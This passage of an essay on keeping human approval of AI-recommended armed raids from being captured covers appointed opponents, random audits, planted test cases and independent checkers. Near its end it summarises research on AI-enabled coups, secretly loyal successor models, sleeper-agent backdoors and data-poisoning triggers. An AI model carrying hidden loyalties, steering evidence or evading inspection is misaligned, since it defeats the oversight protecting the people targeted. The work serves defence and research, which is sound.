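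Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges that could see the whole problem and a proposed answer, with and without a critic that was free to agree with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, judges who heard from the critic endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. These pairings differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human panel could easily make the same mistake by noting that "the opponent has concerns" and then approving a raid without checking them.

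A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. But Michael's human judges sometimes went wrong because they stopped after one round, before either side could expose a false claim. Allowing one written objection and one reply seems a reasonable compromise for a panel with two hours.

An opponent can also mislead. In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the manner of arguing alone could shift verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones when language models made them than when people did. That is a reason to let an AI system search the archive for the opponent but have a person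 write and sign the objection.

### Devil's advocates and red teams

Institutions appointed people to argue the opposing side long before researchers tested the practice. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft* that Pope Sixtus V created the post of devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century. The holder argued against declaring a candidate a saint.

Israeli military intelligence set up an office to challenge its main assessments after the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise. Its analysts had clung to the belief that Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles. Oren's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* reports that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, criticised the government's reliance on military intelligence alone. The new office could send its papers directly to the head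 of military intelligence and to political leaders. Without that direct route, the department whose assessments were being challenged could edit the objections before leaders read them.

Israeli military intelligence had kept a devil's advocate office for about half a century when Hamas attacked in October 2023, and Israel's intelligence services still failed to anticipate the attack. That failure alone doesn't show whether the office missed the danger or its readers dismissed a warning. Either way, such an office works largely from the same reports as the analysts it challenges.

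The 1973 war also prompted William Colby, then head of the CIA, to propose a devil's advocate for American intelligence. Marchio describes this as a largely unknown effort, overshadowed by the "Team B" exercise of 1976. In that exercise, outside experts reviewed the same secret files as the CIA's analysts and wrote a rival estimate of Soviet military strength. The organisers had filled the team with people who already thought the CIA too complacent, so they could largely predict its conclusion. Much of what the team wrote about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated. A ruler who wants raids could choose a team in the same way to argue against a cautious analyst.

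A **red team** is a group that plays the enemy or looks for ways to defeat its own side's plan. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the side playing a hostile Persian Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then sank 16 American warships with missiles and small boats. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and he gave up command. The controllers had a legitimate reason to restart the game, because thousands of troops had come to train and needed the fleet to do so. But once the controllers could overrule the red team's moves, the final result was weak evidence of whether the plan would survive a real enemy.

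A red team attacks a general plan, usually with months to prepare, whereas the panel's appointed opponent has to investigate one house this week. Both are useful, and a red team could look for ways to deceive the approval loop as a whole.

### When dissent becomes a ritual

During the escalation that followed the Tonkin incident, George Ball, the second-ranking official in Lyndon Johnson's State Department, argued repeatedly against sending more forces to Vietnam. James Thomson, who had served on the White House staff, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues turned him into the resident devil's advocate and routinely invited his objections. Ball could feel that he had done his duty and the others that they had listened, and the escalation continued. Ball meant what he said, but once his colleagues saw dissent as his role, they had less reason to ask whether he was right.

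The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere and assigned dissent in experiments published in 2001. Groups that heard from someone who sincerely disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups in which the experimenters had assigned someone to disagree, even when the group knew that the assigned advocate really held the view. In one of the experiments, assigned dissent led people to think of more arguments for their original position.

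In a 2002 study of employees and managers by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues, groups choosing what to read usually preferred articles that supported their first choice. Real disagreement among the members reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did. But an appointed advocate may still be better than nothing. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than those that simply followed an expert's recommendation.

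Most of these experiments gave everyone the same material, so the advocate could offer different arguments but no new facts. An opponent who finds the informant's report that the owner sold the farmhouse in the spring doesn't need to seem sincere, because the panel can check the report. The opponent should therefore spend more time searching for evidence than arguing. The opponent should also look for people who already disagree, such as an analyst who thinks the lorries were carrying grain, and help them explain their views to the panel in their own words.

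### A job description for the panel's opponent

The opponent should be able to see everything the curator can: the register of reports, the raw footage, the system's discarded summaries, and the second source. An opponent who receives only the finished display will mostly argue about its wording. If an informant's name must stay secret, somebody outside the squad can pass on the opponent's questions. The opponent should also know what the drones were assigned to film, since gaps in collection don't appear in the file.

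The curator must not choose which requests the opponent examines. The panel cannot choose well by itself either, because a skilled curator makes the worst requests look ordinary. An opponent should therefore examine every proposed armed assault. For the other requests, an office outside the curator's control could draw cases by lot, and the opponent could add a few that seem suspicious. The office could keep the draw secret from the curator until the file is closed, so that he cannot take care only with the files that will face an opponent.

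If each case takes an opponent a full working day, one person can cover 250 a year, so the panel's 1,000 requests would need four opponents. Suppose an opponent finds the decisive fact in two-thirds of unlawful requests and never persuades the panel to reject a lawful one. Two opponents covering a random half of the requests would reduce wrongful approvals from 300 to 200. Four opponents covering every request would reduce them to 100 out of 400 total approvals, the same result as raising the approval threshold to 0.75. Real opponents will also block some lawful raids, so the office should measure how many lawful and unlawful raids they block.

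The opponent's day should start when the request enters the system, in parallel with the curator's work. If it starts when the panel receives the file, the opponent will have two hours at most. In an emergency the opponent may have only a few minutes, enough to make one phone call or open the latest footage. The panel should know how much time the opponent had, because an objection, or the lack of one, is weaker evidence after ten minutes of work than after a day.

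The opponent should have the right to add evidence to the opening page of the display, alongside the case for the raid and with equal space. The curator should not be able to edit, summarise or move this evidence behind a tab, but may reply once in writing. The opponent should also be free to propose another option, such as a week of surveillance.

The opponent will sometimes find nothing and should be able to say so. An opponent who has to object every time will soon produce stock phrases that the panel learns to skip. The form could include both the strongest evidence against the raid and the opponent's own estimate of the probability that the raid is lawful. The panel would then know whether it was reading a real warning or the best argument for a weak case.

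The panel's members should read both sides and vote separately before they discuss the request. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, a vote among people who had heard a debate did better than their individual judgments before it, while further discussion added nothing for human judges. If one member has noticed the missing school run, a recorded vote also makes it harder for the other two to change that member's mind without a record of the disagreement.

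The opponent shouldn't have a veto, since that would only give the curator a different person to capture. But if the panel overrules an objection, it should have to answer the main point in writing. The answer should be specific enough to check, such as "The sale in the spring fell through, and the land register confirms it," rather than "We considered the opponent's concerns." In perhaps 20 cases a year, the opponent could also demand a day's delay while three different approvers read both sides. The limit would encourage the opponent to save these demands for serious cases. Emergencies would need an exception that the curator can't declare.

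Overruled objections should stay in the file, and investigators should later record who was right. An opponent who objects to lawful and unlawful requests equally often adds no more information than the panel that refused 70 per cent at random. Another useful figure is how many objections cite a document that the curator's display left out. If that number drops to near zero, either the curator has become very honest or the opponent has stopped looking, and the office that appoints opponents should find out which. (The section on keeping checkers independent covers who may dismiss them.)

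## Auditing approvals by random sample and planted cases

An opponent works on a request before the panel votes. After the file is closed, an auditor can compare it with the original records and the loop's logs. By then nobody is in a hurry, and investigators may already know what was in the house. There are too many files to check them all, so the auditor takes a sample.

### How many files to open

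Suppose an insider has altered a share f of the files. The auditor draws n files at random and recognises every altered one. Each draw misses the altered files with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Real auditors overlook things. If an auditor spots only half of the altered files, f in the formula falls by half. The sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is then:

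| Share of files altered | Auditor spots all of them | Auditor spots half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The total number of files has little effect on the sample size needed unless the sample is a large part of the total. For the panel's 1,000 files, an auditor who spots every alteration and never draws the same file twice needs 57 files instead of 59, or 258 instead of 299.

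If all 59 files in a random sample from 1,000 are sound, the auditor can be fairly confident that the insider has altered less than 5 per cent of the 1,000, but 40 of them could still be altered.

Sampling works against repeated manipulation, but an insider who needs only one decisive approval a year has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a 10 per cent sample, and a 59 per cent chance of escaping five years running. Even if the auditor catches him, the raid has already happened. The most serious requests therefore need a full check before the panel votes, with someone tracing every important claim to its source.

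This need not take more work overall. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 requests are for armed assaults at night. An office that can make 100 checks a year could check all 40 in advance and a random 60 of the other 960 afterwards. If an insider has altered one in twenty of those 960 files, the 60 checks still give a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

### What an inspector general found in the FBI's files

The US Justice Department has published an audit of evidence files much like the panel's. When the FBI wants to wiretap or secretly search someone it suspects of working for a foreign power, it applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The judge hears only the government, and the target rarely gets to challenge the order later. The judge depends on the file as the panel does, though these orders don't authorise armed raids.

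Since 2001, the FBI has required agents to keep a "Woods File" for each application, with a document to support every factual statement. The agent and a supervisor sign a form to confirm that they have checked it. The FBI introduced the rule after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications.

In December 2019 the department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported serious errors in four applications to watch one American, all from the FBI's investigation into the 2016 Trump campaign and Russia. To look for the same problem elsewhere, his staff visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications out of more than 700 (Horowitz 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The other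 25 applications all contained statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. They averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

The full report from Horowitz's office, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (DOJ OIG, 2021), gives the final figures. After FBI lawyers rechecked the 29 applications, the department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them. In another 209 places, the Woods File lacked good support, but the FBI later found it in its other records. The FBI also inventoried all its Woods Files since January 2015 and found that at least 183 of more than 7,000 had been missing or incomplete.

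The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment rather than at random, and warn that the results can't be generalized to the rest. This makes it hard to explain why the two counts of missing files differ. If the inventory's rate of about 2.6 per cent was right, a random sample of 29 would include four or more such files less than one time in a hundred. The auditors may have happened to choose untidy offices, or the field offices, which carried out the inventory themselves, may have under-reported missing files. A random sample would have made it easier to test for under-reporting.

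In November 2020 the department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods Files. It did not say how many of them field offices had just rebuilt, and an FBI official told the auditors that a rebuilt file counted as "accounted for". An auditor should therefore copy the files before asking anyone to complete them.

### The dispute over which errors mattered

The department classed four of the 209 errors as material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision. It concluded that none had undermined the case for surveillance. One application said that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he or she had said so to provoke the police. Another described support for a cause as support for a group. A third made the target's use of a bank account look more recent than the evidence showed, and the last error was a missing statement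 about an informant's reliability.

In a press statement in July 2020, the FBI said the non-material errors included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. DOJ OIG pointed out that 124 of the 201 non-material errors known by then were of other kinds. In one error classed as non-material, the application said the target had returned from the country that worried the investigators, while the file named a country on another continent. That error may not have changed the outcome if the other evidence was strong, but it was more serious than a misspelled word or a slightly wrong date.

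One field office complained that the audit was diverting agents towards "picture perfect Woods binders" that documented every small fact, relevant or not. The FBI's general counsel and the department's National Security Division also rejected the inspector general's claim that some of their public statements appeared to tolerate error. They said they had discussed materiality because the court had ordered them to assess it.

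They have a point about proportion. The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, and the FBI and the department reported errors in 64 of those statements, or 2.4 per cent. At that rate, nearly every application would contain at least one error, because each had about 190 statements. Finding errors in almost every file is therefore weak evidence of how many decisions were wrong.

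But the National Security Division, which decides which errors are material, was not neutral, because it also drafts the applications and argues for them in court. FBI staff in the field first dismissed 30 problems that the division later accepted as errors, including one of the four material ones. Internal reviews between 2014 and 2019 had found about 390 problems in applications from the same eight offices, and the reports classed none as material. About 250 of those problems came from FBI reviews that the division's lawyers had never formally received.

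A better test would give the corrected file to a judge who had not seen the original. If judges refuse corrected applications more often than the originals, the errors affected decisions, however either side describes them.

The audit also did not check for relevant facts that agents had left out, because the Woods rule covers only what an application says. An agent could document every sentence about the farmhouse and still omit the school run. After the 2019 report, the department concluded that at least two of those four earlier applications had lacked sufficient grounds, given their misstatements and omissions. In May 2020 the division started separate reviews for completeness. It carried out eight, covering 42 applications, in the six months to February 2021.

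The FBI accepted all the recommendations addressed to it. It moved the files into an electronic system and now requires supervisors to check each statement against its source. Its headquarters now chooses which applications are examined, instead of the local lawyers who do the reviews. The division also plans to stop telling offices in advance which files it will inspect, since the warning allowed an office to gather missing documents before the reviewers arrived. The auditors also suggested that someone independent might verify the file during the application process, but the FBI said only that it was evaluating options. That suggestion was probably the most useful one for an approval process at risk of capture, because the agent and the supervisor both already believe in the case.

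### How airports plant false threats

An audit of old files shows what went wrong, but investigators can't always establish the right answer afterwards. A *planted case* has a known right answer from the start. Airports have used a version of this method, called threat image projection, for decades.

While a security officer looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to one of them. The officer presses a button to flag a suspected threat. A message then shows whether the officer found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm when the software had projected nothing (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). If the threat was a projection, the officer examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

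The method also helps officers stay alert. People are worse at spotting things they seldom see, and real bombs are extremely rare. An approver who almost never receives a bad request may also be worse at spotting one.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. They found that about 100 projections per officer gave a reasonably consistent score, with a reliability of 0.7 (1 means no random error), as long as the threats were hard enough to find. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the officer. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 projections per officer, and 0.9 would take about 390.

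A panel that hears 1,000 requests a year can't reach such numbers. If 3 per cent of its requests are planted, it hears 30 planted cases a year, which take seven and a half working days. That is too few to rank the panel's members, but enough to test the loop. If the loop loses the decisive fact in one case out of ten, there is a 96 per cent chance that this will show up in at least one of the 30 planted cases.

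The planted cases have to look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one projected threat image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Officers found the badly aligned threats more easily. The effect was small. Without these flaws, officers at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8 per cent of projections instead of 11.7 per cent. A planted request could have a more obvious flaw, such as a land register whose entries all date from the same afternoon. A curator who recognises the request as planted will then take care to present its evidence fairly.

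### Why the test should start at the sensor

Projected images test only the officer at the screen. They can't reveal a faulty X-ray machine or a colleague who waves certain bags through, because the software adds the threat after the machine has scanned the bag. Airports therefore also use covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. These cost more but test the whole checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the two methods, using nearly 1,200 covert tests, and found that officers' scores on projected images predicted their performance in the covert tests, so projected images are a fair measure of the individual officer.

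If an auditor enters a test request directly on the panel's screen, the panel may correctly refuse it even though the curator hides the same kind of fact every week. To test every step from the sensors to the panel's decision, the audit office has to stage something for the sensors to detect. It could rent an empty farmhouse, have lorries call there at night, and have a school minibus stop at the gate every morning.

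The auditor then traces the minibus through the loop, checking whether a drone flew in the morning and, if so, whether the footage reached the file, whether the summary mentioned it, and whether the panel could see it on the opening page. It is a good result if the system detects the minibus and never proposes a raid. If a request instead reaches the panel with the lorries but without the minibus, the check has failed, and the office can enter similar facts at later stages, such as after the fusion software, to find out where they disappear.

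Feeding a recording into the drone's data link would be cheaper than renting a farmhouse. But if the sensors sign and number their readings, as they should, the system will reject the recording. To get it accepted, the auditor would need a key that can forge sensor data, and if that key were stolen, it could do more harm than the test prevents.

Some planted cases should be lawful, such as a cellar full of disabled rifles. Otherwise a panel that refused everything would get a perfect score.

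Planted cases, like random samples, can miss a curator who distorts the evidence for one particular house and treats all 30 tests honestly. The office should therefore model some of the planted cases on the requests that a ruler or insider would most want approved.

A planted warrant application would put a false statement in front of a judge, so a legislature should authorise the programme first. Judges can know that the programme exists without knowing which files are tests, just as airport officers know about the projected images.

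### Keeping a test from releasing force

As the NORAD alarm of 1979 showed, a test can set off a real response. An approval loop that runs live tests therefore needs several barriers between a planted request and a real raid:

1. The site is empty by the time the request reaches the panel, and far enough from neighbours that a mistaken raid would not endanger them.
2. The dispatcher's equipment needs a release code for every order, real or planted. A device that the audit office controls issues the code automatically for real orders and withholds it for planted ones. The curator can't tell them apart before the vote, because every order goes through the same step.
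3. If the device fails, no team leaves until an officer from the audit office has confirmed by telephone that the order is not a test.
4. That officer can also recall a team that is already on the road.
5. After the vote, the office tells the panel that the case was a test, and removes its traces from the registers and from any data used for training. Otherwise a later, real request might cite the invented lorries.

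Someone could use the release device to block lawful operations. To detect this, the audit office should keep a sealed list of planted cases, and once a month someone from outside the office should compare the list with the codes the device withheld.

These barriers may be good enough for a police raid that takes hours to prepare, but not for an air strike that can follow approval within minutes. For such strikes, it is safer to test a copy of the loop that has no connection to any weapon, even though the curator may recognise the copy.

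### Signs of capture

Samples and planted cases produce records in which an auditor can look for capture. Every sign has an innocent explanation, so the auditor also needs a way to tell the two apart:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates depend on who prepared the file | Curators handle different kinds of request | Assign requests to curators at random |
| A second panel that sees the full file reverses many approvals | Panels often disagree anyway | Show another panel the original display |
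| Planted facts never reach the screen | Too few drone hours or analysts | Enter the same kind of fact at later stages |
| Nearly all errors favour the use of force | Staff believe in their cases, or auditors look only for such errors | Record errors in both directions |
| Documents in the file are newer than the approval | Late filing | Copy the files without notice |

For example, suppose the office randomly assigns 500 requests to each of two analysts. The panel approves 60 per cent of one analyst's requests and 45 per cent of the other's. Chance would explain a gap of about six points either way, so a 15-point gap means the analysts' work is affecting the decisions. The office still has to find out which analyst is misleading the panel, or whether both are. The display-swap test checks a recommending system in the same way.

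Approvals that stay the same when the facts change are another version of this sign. If a ceasefire empties half of the region's weapons stores and the panel still approves 50 raids a month, its decisions probably don't depend on what is in the buildings.

An audit that counts reversals needs a control group, because a new panel may refuse some approved requests even when it sees the same display. If a second panel reads the full files of 100 approved requests and refuses 35, and a third panel sees only the original displays and refuses 10, about 25 of the reversals are due to the display. The auditor should also check some refused requests, because a curator may want to protect certain buildings from a search.

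The direction of errors is informative because careless mistakes should sometimes help the case for force and sometimes hurt it. If ten independent mistakes were equally likely to do either, all ten would help the case only about once in a thousand times. At least three of the four material errors in the FBI's applications made the target look more suspicious. Four is a very small sample, though, and an agent who sincerely believes in a case can make one-sided mistakes without intending to deceive.

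### Monitoring the pattern instead of the case

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks that approving single cases is the wrong use of human judgment in war. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he describes soldiers who have a report connecting a threat with a white van. When they see one, they have to judge it by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the person is relying on intuition under stress.

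He also argues that someone always has to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians, and that commanders should settle that tradeoff in advance rather than leave it to a tired operator. Operators would then watch the system as a whole for strange outputs or attacks drifting from the expected pattern, and step in when it was failing.

His criticism is strongest where the approver has no more information than the system and only seconds to decide, since such an approver has little beyond a formal veto. Monitoring can also reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a jump in recommendations after a software update makes the system less selective.

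Monitoring works less well against a curator who wants only a few approvals. Suppose the panel normally approves 60 per cent of its 1,000 requests a year. The yearly total will vary by about 30 either way by chance alone. A monitor will probably notice 60 extra approvals by the end of the year but could not detect a single one, which may matter more than the other 600 if it is for a raid on the ruler's main opponent.

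The expected pattern can also be wrong from the start. If the curator has steered the panel since its first day, the captured approval rate becomes the normal one, and the rate under an honest curator would look abnormal. The people watching the pattern also rely on a display. If the vendor supplies it, or if the system reports the results of its own strikes, the curator can steer them as easily as the approvers. They need figures from outside the system, such as hospital records, complaints, and the results of random audits and planted cases.

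Santoro's proposal to settle the balance of errors in advance has a similar problem. Whoever approves the design relies on somebody's test results, and one misleading report at that stage affects every later case. An independent office should therefore examine the design evidence at least as thoroughly as a request for an armed assault.

How to divide spending between monitoring and individual approvals depends mainly on the time available. At 17 seconds per target, another approver would add little, and the money is better spent on monitoring, automatic limits and a slower pace. A panel with two hours and its own source of facts can learn things about a farmhouse that the system doesn't have. Santoro's argument leaves out this situation.

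## Keeping the checkers independent of those they check

The opponent, the auditor and the laboratory that dismantles the signing devices can each find what a curator has hidden, but each has an employer. If the minister who wants the farmhouse raided can dismiss the auditor, the panel keeps that check only as long as the minister tolerates the auditor's findings.

For every channel, a designer should ask who appoints the people in it, who pays them, who grants their security clearances, who can dismiss them, and who can cut off their data. A curator who holds any one of these powers can often disable the channel.

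### Five ways to control a checker

Controlling auditors through appointment attracts the least attention, because a ruler who picks a like-minded auditor never has to overrule one. The organisers of the Team B exercise largely settled its conclusion when they chose its members.

Being paid by the company they check can divide checkers' loyalty, even when everyone follows the rules. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the company's 737 MAX airliner for the American aviation regulator. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional inquiry criticised this conflict of interest.

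Checkers need security clearances wherever the evidence is secret. In 2006 the US Justice Department's ethics office had to drop an inquiry into the role of department lawyers in a warrantless wiretapping programme, because President George W. Bush refused the investigators clearances. The investigators received them late in 2007, under a new attorney general.

The department's inspector general also had trouble getting records. From 2010 the FBI withheld some from his office, including wiretap and grand jury material, arguing that other laws restricted access. The dispute lasted until 2016, when Congress strengthened the right of inspectors general to obtain records.

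Dismissal is the most visible of the five, and a ruler may not need it. Suppose the panel's audit office has ten staff who make 100 checks a year, 40 on armed night assaults and 60 on a random sample of the rest. Two people leave each year, and the minister's department is slow to clear their replacements. After three years, the four remaining staff can make 40 checks. The night assaults take up all of them, so the office no longer checks a random sample of the rest, even though the minister has dismissed nobody.

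### Which channels survive which curators

The table assumes that each channel belongs to the executive branch but not to the requesting agency or the vendor. "Yes" means the channel can still expose or block that curator's manipulation.

| Channel or safeguard | Ruler | Insider | Vendor | Recommending system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of reports in another office | No: commands both offices | Yes, for reports already filed | Yes, on separate software | Yes, if people make the entries |
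| Signed, numbered sensor data | No: decides where sensors point | Yes, against alteration | Yes, if others hold the keys | Partly: its summary can still mislead |
| Separate signing device | No: can order a replacement | Yes, for the order | Yes, after a laboratory examines it | Partly: covers the order, not the evidence |
| Automatic limits | No, if the ruler can change them | Yes, up to the limit | Yes, if it can't change them | Yes, up to the limit |
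| Display-swap test | No: can cancel it | Partly: finds repeated selection | Yes, if it can't choose the cases | Yes, for evidence that exists |
| Raw data on a direct line | No: decides where sensors point | Yes | Yes, on separate software | Yes, if a person picks the clips |
| Another agency's sensor | No: commands both agencies | Yes | Yes, on separate software | Yes, if the data arrive unfused |
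| Commercial satellite images | Partly: can cut the budget or press the seller | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a person reads them |
| Witness on the spot | Partly: can frighten the witness | Yes, if an outsider asks the questions | Yes | Yes |
| Appointed opponent | No: picks the opponent | Yes, with full access | Partly: may search with its tools | Partly: may search with its help |
| Random audit | No: can dismiss the auditor | Partly: misses rare alterations | Yes, with independent logs | Yes, with the original records |
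| Planted cases | No: can find out which they are | Partly: misses a single target | Yes, if it can't recognise them | Yes, if it can't recognise them |

An insider, a vendor or a recommending system would struggle to defeat several of these channels at once. A ruler who commands the executive can defeat nearly all of them, and may be able to cut off even commercial satellite images. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had supplied through its own account with the seller. An approver's office that orders images through a ministry's contract could lose access in the same way.

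A channel for checking a ruler needs to answer to someone else, such as a court or a legislature, or the ruler can shut it down. GAO, for example, audits for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. The White House can still weaken it. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that the president's budget director, Russell Vought, said GAO "shouldn't exist" and told agencies in a March memo that its views were "not binding". GAO's recommendations never had the force of law, so the memo mainly discourages agencies from following them voluntarily. GAO also can't stop a strike, since it usually reports months afterwards, and it depends on the departments it audits for most of its information.

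### A ruler who no longer needs people

A ruler who commands every office still needs people to carry out orders. An unlawful raid requires an analyst to write the file, someone to approve it and a team to enter the house, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

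The first is an AI workforce *loyal to one leader*. In one of their scenarios, a government replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots then sometimes obey the head of state even when the order is illegal. This can happen even if nobody planned a coup when setting up the system.

The second is *secret loyalty*. The head of an AI company replaces employees with obedient AI systems and has those systems build a successor that hides its allegiance. That successor helps build the next, until one with the same allegiance passes the armed forces' tests and enters service.

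The third danger is *exclusive access*, where only a few officials or executives can use the best systems for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. This makes the other two dangers worse, because the same people could use those systems to hide a loyalty from outside inspectors.

All three depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and in 2025 the three authors wrote that existing systems fell well short of this. They said people disagreed widely about when such AI might arrive, but that many researchers and industry leaders considered five or ten years plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly through high-stakes work because organisations have to adapt to it. They were writing about AI in general, but if they are right, rulers will need human staff for longer, and legislators will have more time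 to protect the checkers. An approval loop is exposed earlier than a whole state, though, because a system that only selects and summarises evidence already replaces analysts who might have objected to what the file left out.

Experiments give some support to the worry about secret loyalty. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers installed it on purpose, so the experiment shows only that such behaviour can persist. It is not evidence that anyone has put it into a military system.

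Whether inspectors could find it depends partly on their access. In another Anthropic experiment, published in March 2025, four teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Four teams are a small sample, but an inspector limited to the vendor's chat window should expect to miss things.

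### What several suppliers can and can't do

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It says outside experts should audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security rules should also apply to a company's senior executives. It also recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and that the executive and legislative branches both build the technical skill to oversee them.

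In an approval loop, how suppliers divide the work matters more than how many there are. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of supplying a secretly disloyal system. If each handles a third of the requests, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one system is disloyal, and anyone who can steer a request to that system can exploit its disloyalty. If two suppliers must independently support every request, the chance that both systems in a given pair are disloyal is 0.25 per cent. Splitting the requests among suppliers does, however, limit how much force one supplier can misuse, which is the main concern in a coup.

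The suppliers' faults may not be independent, as the work on models' shared errors showed. Their models can also be trained on the same poisoned data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents could give models of quite different sizes the same hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than loyalty to a person. But two companies that train on the same web pages could both pick up such a trigger without either knowing.

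American policy since then agrees with only part of this advice. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly, partly to avoid depending on a single vendor. It also tells them to make sure no company can disable a fielded AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval.

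That second order weakens one of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups*. *AI-Enabled Coups* concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections, but argues that a leader can't unilaterally remove some, such as terms of service that the software enforces. But a president can at least refuse to buy systems with such terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

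The government has a good argument against letting a company switch off a targeting system in wartime, since the company is unelected and also controls what evidence human approvers see. But if only the executive may change the system, the company can no longer act as a check on the executive. A better rule for an approval loop would also require consent from a body that answers to neither of them before anyone changes the display, the thresholds or the logs.

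### American checkers since 2025

Recent events in the United States show how quickly a government can weaken checks inside its executive branch. These events are not evidence that anyone has altered a commander's display, and elected governments have legitimate reasons to reorganise their staff.

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee the testing of major weapons independently of those who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, ended its contractor support within a week and replaced its acting director (Military Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required, and the change would save more than $300 million a year.

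Unnamed sources gave Defense News a further reason for the cuts. They described long-standing tension between the office and the armed services, but said the final provocation was the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. One said the office had heard that the project "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump", according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). The sources are anonymous and may have opposed the cuts, so the motive remains uncertain.

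The effect on the office's capacity is clearer. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a GAO review which found that the office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so not all of the drop is lost scrutiny. But remaining staff told GAO they were covering more weapons, often outside their expertise. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast route to the field.

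GAO identified a risk that faults would go undetected, but no case in which one had reached the troops. Hegseth has defended a faster approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." GAO reports that, as of June 2026, the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. The public has since lost access to some of the test results, as Terrill (2026) reported in August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

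In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The White House cited changing priorities. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before dismissing an inspector general. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken that law but did not order the inspectors reinstated, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. The notice rule therefore gives Congress a chance to object, but it doesn't guarantee that an inspector will keep the job.

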